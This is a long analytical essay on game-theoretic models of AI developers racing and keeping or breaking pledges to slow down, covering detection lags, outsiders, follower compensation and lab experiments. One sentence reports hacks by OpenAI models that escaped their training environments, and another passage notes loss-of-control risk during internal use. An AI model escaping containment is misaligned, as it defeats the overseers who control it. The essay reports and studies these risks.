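Patience always helps a pledge in the simple game, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps only if the hazard rises as the race goes on. With a constant hazard, neither λ nor the cutoffs depend on r, because each firm reacts to the other instantly and a breach brings no quick profit to weigh against later losses. With a rising hazard, a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. In the worked case, making the firms more patient by lowering r from 3 to 2 raises λ from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the second cutoff, so endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

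Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing, even though it makes racing safer as well. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 in the worked case lowers λ from 0.9 to about 0.54. But firms that pace can now advance at three quarters of full speed, so they give up less, and the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The firms are again just above the second cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller sacrifice from pacing outweighs the added safety of racing whenever the hazard rises, as they assume, no faster than in proportion to distance once it is above the threshold. However, if the hazard rises gently enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up with racing firms.

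The pacing strategy is more forgiving than a grim trigger, which punishes a breakaway with endless racing. If one firm breaks away, it stops at a lead of its choosing and waits while the other races to catch up. Once they are level, both resume pacing. With the profits described above, the grim trigger sustains pacing under exactly the same condition, the first cutoff, so its harsher punishment does not widen the range in which a pledge can hold. The threat of endless racing may also stop being believable if the hazard can exceed (1 − g)α.

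A pledge can also come too late. If two evenly matched firms are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up growth while still risking catastrophe. Beyond some distance from the threshold, they do better to keep racing. In the worked case, that distance is about 0.65, which two racing firms would reach after 1.3 units of time. Firms that paused then would have only about a one in fifteen chance of lasting until safety caught up, so they would rather collect what profits they can.

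The pledge that suits the firms best may not be the safest. For a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, with r + λ below α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium that leaves both firms better off than pacing does. The firms take turns at risky development, and each holds back while the other moves ahead because it expects its own turn later. Such an agreement could be stable and still expose everyone outside it to danger that pacing would avoid.

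Below the first cutoff permanent pacing is impossible, but some lesser restraint might survive if firms could reward each other for past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh rule out even this, for firms that start level at the threshold, when

r + λ > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

Each firm can secure the racing payoff on its own, so any agreement must give the pair at least twice that amount. When the firms discount the future heavily enough, no pattern of development other than racing earns that much. In the worked case the right side equals 5, and with r at 3 and λ below 0.5, the left side stays below 3.5. For those firms, a low hazard therefore rules out a lasting pledge to pace, but not necessarily every temporary or partial one.

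They also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium, provided that r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. The limit holds because a firm can always guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster, and a sufficiently dangerous race would give it less than that minimum.

All of these results concern firms that see each other's capabilities at once, and hidden internal models make pacing harder.

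### Why shared danger may fail to deter

These models descend from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), which has only one round. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 and has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity e ranges from 0, if they do not care who succeeds, to 1, if they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

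When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if that exceeds 1. For two teams with μ and e both at 1, the result is s = 0.5 and an even chance of disaster. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety. Knowledge makes matters worse in this case: if each team learns its own capability, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to gamble.

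Hostility therefore adds to the danger here, whereas a larger β made a pledge easier to keep in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hostility and β are not identical, but much of the difference in results comes from whether firms compete once or repeatedly. Hostility can only add to the gain from winning a single contest, but in a continuing relationship it also makes the fallback worse, which gives firms a reason to avoid it.

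Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Two players can deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system proves safe, which happens with probability π. If it proves unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. With nothing left for the follower, the payoffs are

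Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The term with D appears in both lines and drops out when a player compares them. Take V = 10, π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 20. The leader expects to lose 6 and the follower to lose 10, so each player wants to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D doubles, the expected losses become 16 and 20, and the advantage of leading is still 4. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms race if the market is large enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

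Tan's result depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan explicitly takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the player compares deploying first with watching the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. If both sides believe in a pledge, waiting means that neither deploys. That outcome is worth 0 in the numerical example, so the whole of D counts against deploying. The hazard matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the other firm may slow down too. If the other firm will not, Tan's reasoning applies again. A firm that is level with a committed racer, or behind it, cannot reduce the danger by slowing, because the racer sets the frontier.

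Experiments have so far tested a milder risk than the one in Tan's argument, which nobody can escape through their own caution alone. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each player built up a private risk and could escape it by being careful.

### How much of the race is rivalry

A developer may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because they bear most of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two influences separately. In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance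 of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything all three have at stake.

Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule set to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. Gan also calculates what would happen with only one of the two influences. The last column below shows how much cumulative hazard would have to fall for a laboratory, or the industry under the common rule, to accept one more month of delay.

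| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Cut in hazard needed for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| Contest only, each laboratory counting all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 33% | 2.75% |
| No contest, each counting a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 12% | 0.75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 0.25% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which influence is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If the laboratories already count all their hazard, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters this much because the two influences multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples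 the weight it gives to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

Gan presents the inputs as illustrative scenario values. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. Since discounting and the neglected hazard explain very little research by themselves, this choice almost guarantees the contest a large role. The contest's share also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the share falls to 69 per cent when the contest is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second. The average is 44 per cent, which makes the neglected hazard the larger influence on average.

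What could best support a pledge depends on why developers are tempted to break it. If the main reason is the race to win, dividing the prize among them would weaken the temptation most. Making each developer pay for the danger it creates would do more if the main reason is that developers neglect the shared risk. Tan's model allows for both remedies.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But each laboratory in this model chooses its research share only once, so its rivals cannot respond to a breach. The calculation therefore measures the temptation to break the pledge but leaves out the value of the continuing relationship, which might offset it. It does give some idea of the position of a laboratory that keeps the pledge alone. If one laboratory slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research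 only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

### When developers disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard, and each knows that the other knows it. Actual developers agree far less about the hazard. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 per cent with surveys of AI researchers, whose medians run from 5 to 10 per cent. These figures answer different questions, and one would expect a higher figure for a race at full speed, but the spread is very wide.

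In the middle region of the model, a modest disagreement about the hazard is enough to break a pledge. Suppose one developer estimates the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, with the other numbers unchanged from the worked case. The second developer then expects a payoff of 1/2.3, or about 0.435, from racing and 0.40 from pacing. It can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so the threat of a race will not deter it. The first developer would have preferred to pace, but it races too because its rival will race regardless.

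Making the first developer more worried would not help. If it believed the hazard to be 2 or 5 instead of 0.9, it would value pacing even more highly relative to racing, but once level with a committed racer it could no longer lower the danger by slowing down. The pledge depends on whether the least worried developer's estimate is above or below the first cutoff, here 0.5. A developer at 0.55 could keep a pledge that one at 0.45 would break, so the two estimates need not be far apart for the pledge to fail.

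The more worried developer might be able to preserve the pledge by paying the less worried one, if competition law allowed it. The less worried developer needs about 0.035 per unit of initial profit to make up for pacing, and the more worried one gains about 0.055 from pacing, so it could make the payment and still benefit slightly. If the less worried developer saw no danger, it would need 0.10, which is more than its rival would pay.

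Developers sometimes disagree about who is more careful rather than about how dangerous the technology is. Tan shows that a developer that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by D. If D is 20 and a developer believes its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance, this adds 2 to the advantage of leading. A larger catastrophe therefore strengthens this reason to go first. Two developers could each believe their own system is more likely to be safe. At least one would be wrong, but both would hurry for the sake of safety.

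The public debate of September 2026 revealed differences of both kinds. Amodei and Altman favoured pacing, while some other executives resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the worries as "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Nvidia's customers, rather than Nvidia, would have to keep a pacing pledge. Meta, however, develops frontier models itself, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

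In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that the market already rewards alignment because customers will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Customers may well punish a company whose product misbehaves, but they have much less influence over a model that a company uses only internally. And if a catastrophe ends every developer's profits, customers will have no careful competitor to switch to.

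Huang also called the choice between speed and safety a false one. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this is close to a claim that g is nearly 1, meaning that safety can almost keep up with racing. A developer that believed this would expect to give up little by signing a pledge to pace, but it might still refuse because it distrusted whoever would define the safe pace.

Executives' public statements are also weak evidence of what they believe. A developer that wants to race has a reason to play down the danger, and one that has fallen behind has a reason to exaggerate it, since a general slowdown would give it time to catch up. Actual beliefs can change, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that each choose once between racing and pausing. In this model, as the perceived harm from losing control rises, the outcome for evenly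 matched rivals moves from an unavoidable race through a game of trust to a mutual pause. The paper cites expert statements and opinion polls as signs that this perceived harm is increasing.

But a pledge holds only if particular developers' estimates of the risk rise above the cutoff, which may not happen even when the average estimate rises. Two hacks by OpenAI models that had escaped their training environments strengthened other executives' support for a slowdown, but Zuckerberg and Huang rejected one months later.

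## Leaders, followers and developers who never signed

Two developers that agree about the danger can still fail to keep a pledge if one of them is well ahead. Suppose both promise to stay below the same level of capability. The leader reaches that level first and loses its lead while it waits. If both instead promise to advance at the same speed, the follower stays behind and may see breaking the pledge as its only chance of winning.

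In the running example, suppose a common speed limit leaves the follower with 1.5 per quarter instead of 3. If it raced alone, it would gain 3.5 immediately and lose only about 2.4 later from the collapse of the pledge, so it races. It would need at least 1.7 per quarter to prefer complying.

Under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader chooses whether to wait or keep racing. In the worked case from the previous section, a leader at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1 earns 0.370 per unit of its initial profit by pacing until its rival arrives, and 0.345 by racing. With a lead of 0.4, the wait is four times as long and pacing earns only 0.339, so the leader keeps racing. The break-even lead is about 0.29. The follower also has a reason to hurry, because waiting is less attractive to the leader when the follower is slow.

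### Paying the follower in knowledge

A different bargain lets the leader keep its lead and compensates the follower for accepting it. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) take the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states can each pay for research in every period. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery at the frontier has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race and then benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. The states split the benefit of an ordinary discovery they both know, while the leader gets the whole benefit of one that it alone knows.

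Under the pact, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts research, cooperation ends permanently. The leader is certain to win, and the follower gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new technology.

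Whether both prefer to keep this pact depends on the gap. In one numerical example, it enforces itself only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead:

- **One discovery ahead.** The follower has a good enough chance of overtaking that it would rather race.
- **Two discoveries ahead.** The follower prefers free knowledge to a poor chance of winning, and the leader still fears being overtaken. Both comply.
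- **Three or more ahead.** The leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

Other numbers give a wider range, or none. The value of an ordinary discovery matters most, because it determines whether a follower with no hope of winning would still do research:

| Value of an ordinary discovery | Gaps at which the follower can stay out of the race |
|---|---|
| Low | Every gap above some minimum. A distant follower accepts the pact or gives up without one |
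| Middle | Only gaps between a lower and an upper limit |
| High | None |

The middle row also requires that discoveries come quickly, that each is unlikely to be the transformative one, and that the stakes of the final prize are high. Stafford and Trager derived these conditions partly by numerical computation. The need for high stakes is surprising. In the example, the loser of the race loses 4 in every later period. If the loss were only 1, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race and would break it at every gap.

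A pact that holds at a gap of two discoveries but fails at one or three would be hard to use. Stafford and Trager don't specify how to count discoveries in practice, and two developers that measured the gap differently might not both believe the pact would hold.

Stafford and Trager also compare shared knowledge with money. In the running example, a payment of 0.5 a quarter kept the less committed developer in the pledge, but the two developers' positions never changed. In their model, a leader that pays a follower to stop research keeps pulling ahead, and each discovery leaves it with less to fear from a race. At some point it could stop paying without provoking one. A follower that foresees this will start racing before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and the deal can unravel back to the first payment. Shared knowledge avoids this by keeping the follower close enough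 to remain a threat. Money works in some cases, including a few where shared knowledge does not, but it fails when ordinary discoveries come fast and the transformative one is far off.

The arrangement can hold even if the follower can do research in secret. In one extension that allows this, the follower still gains nothing by cheating under some conditions, such as when the transformative discovery is many periods away or accidents are likely and damaging.

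The draft's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between them and the countries that had them, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968 only after the superpowers had added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. But the draft also reports evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance seem more likely to pursue weapons. The same risk would exist in AI, because the knowledge that keeps a follower's threat credible also helps it race if the pact fails.

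No known pledge between AI companies has this form. OpenAI's Charter came closest by promising that OpenAI, as the follower, would stop competing and assist the leader, but the leader owed nothing in return.

### How people behave when they fall behind

In these models, a follower calculates its chances. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when they can see that they are losing. Between June 2024 and July 2025, 471 people joined the experiment online, and 340 completed it. Each took the role of a company and raced against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

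In each round the players earned the small payoffs given earlier, but most of the money was in a final prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. Only the winner could lose their earnings for having played Unsafe. A winner who had always played Unsafe lost everything they had earned in the race, including the prize, with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

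The main planned test found no effect of maximum risk on participants' choices. They chose Unsafe in about 56 per cent of rounds whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of 0.03. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent, modestly higher than in the other two groups (d = 0.34 and 0.32). How much risk a participant accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

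The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. In a separate regression that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

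The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the fullest model, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the estimates for the other cases:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Participant Safe, opponent Unsafe | −8% |
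| Participant Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

The first estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model omits the participant's opening choice. When participants had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play, not less. Position in the race also partly results from earlier choices, since Unsafe moves a player ahead faster. The data are compatible with careful players taking more risks once they fall behind, but they do not show that followers in general do.

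The round-by-round payoffs form a Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, which further limits what the experiment can show. A participant who followed an opponent into Unsafe might have been retaliating, trying to catch up or choosing the better-paid option. The 10 per cent group was also below the threshold of about 13 per cent at which recklessness starts to hurt the pair, so its players had no joint interest in restraint. Participants made no promises to each other and could not talk, so the experiment measures how rivalry affects their choices but cannot show whether a follower would keep its word.

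*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported on language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the averages for seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most models stuck to a few patterns of play, whereas people used many.

In the follow-up's races with three to five players, the effect of position on GPT-5-nano depended on its instructions. Without an assigned personality, it chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When told to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe in 63 per cent of decisions when leading and 50 per cent when last. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players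 rose.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22 per cent. That model was not one of the seven models, and the result may not apply to stronger ones. Still, the follow-up gives little independent support to the claim that falling behind makes players reckless.

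### More laboratories, and one that slows alone

With more than two developers, each has more rivals to outrun. Gan's model of laboratories competing for a prize shows how much difference this makes:

| Laboratories | Cut in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
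| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With each additional laboratory, every laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates (a quarter instead of a third when the fourth arrives) and has one more rival from which it can take the prize. With four laboratories, research gets as much computing power as the model allows, since 5 per cent always goes to safety.

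The steepness of these figures depends on assuming that the number of laboratories doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If every additional laboratory adds its own danger, each one may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

When one laboratory slows alone, its rivals may slow too or speed up. Gan finds that, for a small slowdown from a level race, the others slow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of laboratories. This always holds with two laboratories. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is below this threshold, the others speed up, because a rival's restraint improves their odds and makes extra speed more rewarding.

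In the three-laboratory case, rivals respond to a larger slowdown by slowing a little themselves. If one laboratory cuts research from 50 to 10 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs to 46 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 per cent. If all three cut to 10 per cent, it falls to 52 per cent. Cutting alone thus achieves 30 per cent of the reduction in risk that a joint cut would, slightly less than the laboratory's one-third share of the industry. Everyone benefits, but the laboratory that makes the large cut gives up much of its chance at the prize.

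Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capabilities findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, and none could get ahead. With three laboratories, extra research at one would move the frontier a third as far as the same increase at all three. That laboratory would cause a third of the extra danger and bring forward its own arrival by a third as much, so it would face the same trade-off between danger and speed as under a common rule. In the model, research falls to 0.06 per cent of computing power, the same level as under the common rule and lower than if only the contest were removed.

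This result holds only if laboratories publish all their research immediately. A laboratory that delays publication by some months gains a head start of the same length, and keeping research private restores the contest. The result also does not explain why a leader would agree to publish. Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares only older discoveries and keeps its advantage, but with full publication it would lose its whole lead.

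### How many parties a pledge can hold

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many countries would join an environmental treaty. He called a treaty self-enforcing only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. This test is hard to meet because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint without having to restrain themselves.

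A simple version of the theory has six identical developers. Each unit of restraint by any developer is worth 1 to each of the six, and a developer that restrains itself by q units gives up q²/2 to do so. A developer that considers only itself chooses one unit. If k developers sign a treaty and maximize their joint payoff, each chooses k units, because every unit benefits all k members. When a member leaves, the others lower their restraint to what is best for the smaller group.

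| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 25.5 |

The largest treaty that holds has three members. Each member gets 7.5, compared with 5.5 if nobody had signed, and each of the three outsiders gets 11.5. A treaty of all six would give everyone 18, but any member could get 25.5 by leaving. The limit is three however many developers there are. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett found that treaties could hold many more members, but only when full cooperation would have gained the members little.

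The punishment in this example is much milder than a grim trigger, because the remaining members reduce their restraint only as far as suits them. A grim trigger could keep all six developers in the agreement if they believed the threat. But carrying it out after one departure would require the other five to give up an arrangement that still benefited them, and each would have reason to propose continuing without the sixth.

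In Barrett's setting, every tonne of emissions avoided helps, no matter who avoids it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable developer, so an outsider level with the members can cancel the effect of their restraint entirely. An outsider far behind them cannot do so until it catches up. For AI, the number of developers outside a pledge may therefore matter less than how far behind they are.

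### Outsiders a few months behind

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 are all American, and many of the strongest developers outside it are Chinese. Several of these Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and modify the models.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses a different index, put the best open model it listed, GLM-5.2, 3.4 months behind the first closed model with the same score. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on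 public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. These comparisons all omit the unreleased models that leading developers use internally, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably greater.

Outsiders four months behind the members of a pledge could need more than four months to catch up if the members stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. A follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the leader pauses, this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. With the other numbers unchanged, a follower three months behind would need about nine.

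These are scenario values, and the outcome depends heavily on the follower's computing power. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause also gives outsiders time to add chips, so the members cannot count on the same margin later.

Until outsiders catch up, the members build the most capable systems, and their restraint lowers the danger from those systems. It does less to prevent harm that weaker models can already cause. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

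Outsiders also complicate the case for sharing knowledge. If members shared their findings, they would have no reason to race each other, but outsiders who could read those findings would catch up sooner. Stafford and Trager's pact avoids some of this problem because the leader shares only older discoveries, and only with a follower that has stopped its own research. Outsiders can still use whatever leaks or is published, and they can keep racing because they have promised nothing.

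## How quickly and reliably a breach is seen

Outsiders race openly. A developer that has signed the pledge can also race, in secret, and it gains more the longer the others take to notice. The running example has so far assumed that a rival discovers a breach by the end of the quarter and races from the next quarter on. Suppose instead that the cheating developer races alone for k quarters before its rival responds. It earns T in each of those quarters and P in every later one:

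T + δT + … + δᵏ⁻¹T + δᵏP / (1 − δ)

Complying is still worth C / (1 − δ), so by the same steps as before, the developer prefers to comply if

δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

When k = 1, this is the basic condition. At δ = 0.83, δᵏ falls to about 0.69 after two quarters, 0.57 after three and 0.47 after four. If T is 5, the right side is 0.5, so the pledge survives a detection delay of three quarters but not four. If a breakthrough raises T to 9, the right side is 0.75, and the pledge survives only if the rival responds after one quarter.

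| Quarters before the rival responds | Gain from the breach, T = 5 | Gain from the breach, T = 9 | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 15.1 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

A pledge can hold even when detection is uncertain. Suppose a breach is discovered with probability q at the end of the quarter in which it happens, and otherwise is never discovered. A one-quarter breach then gains 2 and loses 9.8 with probability q, so the pledge holds if q is at least about 0.2. If T is 9, q must be at least 0.61. Inspections that catch about one breach in five are therefore enough when the temptation is moderate, provided that they never stop.

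The example is unrealistic in one respect, because a developer that complies while its rival races earns 0 instead of 3 and would surely notice. A breach can stay secret only if it does not hurt the complying developer until later.

### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies can keep a breach secret in this way because they finish training a model well before they sell it, and until release the model takes no customers from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their pacing model as a fixed lag L. Each firm's progress reaches the market, becomes visible to its rival, and starts to produce profits and danger only after this lag.

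A firm that breaks the pledge races from the start while its rival, seeing nothing, continues to pace for a time L. The rival then races too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap of (1 − g)L that has opened up. With a constant hazard λ, the breach is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. As before, r is the discount rate, g the speed of safety research, and α and β measure how strongly a firm's profits respond to its own progress and to its rival's. The first term covers the period in which the rival still paces, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth 1 / [r − g(α − β)], as it was without the lag. The longest lag at which the pledge can hold, L*, is the one that makes the two values equal.

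This example again uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, but holds the hazard constant at 0.9 because this result does not allow it to rise without limit, as it did in the earlier worked case. Then a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. With no lag, a breach is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, the same as an open race. As the lag grows, the value of a breach approaches 1/2.4, or 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. Breaching and pacing are worth the same when e^(−2.4L) is about 0.232, so L* is about 0.61. A firm that cheats for that long builds a permanent lead of 0.30, and its profits in the race that follows are about 36 per cent higher than in a level race.

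The 0.61 is in the model's units of time, not years. If the units are chosen so that firms discount profits by 10 per cent a year, 0.61 units is about 18 years. If they are chosen so that a year of racing multiplies a firm's profits by seven against a rival that stands still, 0.61 units is about seven months, but the firm then discounts its profits at an absurd 300 per cent a year. The way L* changes with the hazard is more informative:

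| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at every lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, each firm would rather pace even if its rival never reacted to a breach, so visibility matters only in the middle region. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium however long a breach takes to detect.

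Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. A developer that makes this commitment removes its own temptation to cheat in secret, and its rival can trust it more. But the rival's temptation depends on what the rival hides, so a pledge between the two needs both to make the commitment.

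The assumption that danger begins at release is doubtful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If so, a secret breach endangers the cheating firm before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. It also endangers everyone else without their knowledge.

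### Waiting for the other to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two firms that both want to stop might fail to.

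In this model, two firms each advance at full speed until they stop for good. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits and face no more risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level of capability at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

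Now let the news travel slowly, so that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first stands still while its rival moves ahead, and the danger to both continues until the news arrives. In one numerical example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, which means that a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever 1.18. The other options depend on the delay:

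| Average delay of the news | Stopping first | Racing on after the rival has stopped, until the news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 units, stopping first is worse for a firm than racing forever, so a race between the two firms can continue until disaster. The limit is so high because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. At a delay of 15 units, news of a stop has only a one in sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster, yet a firm is still just willing to stop first.

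With faster news, both firms stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each wants to stop second because the second to stop gets ahead while the first stands still. Both therefore hesitate, but only briefly if news is fast, because the advantage of going second is then small and both lose from every moment of delay. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the average delay.

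The analysis changes when each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, but a developer that saw no danger would behave the same way. The firms can stop either together on a known date or one after the other. In both cases, a firm that stops when its rival never does gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 from racing, a loss of 0.44. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44 divided by what the firm gains if it is.

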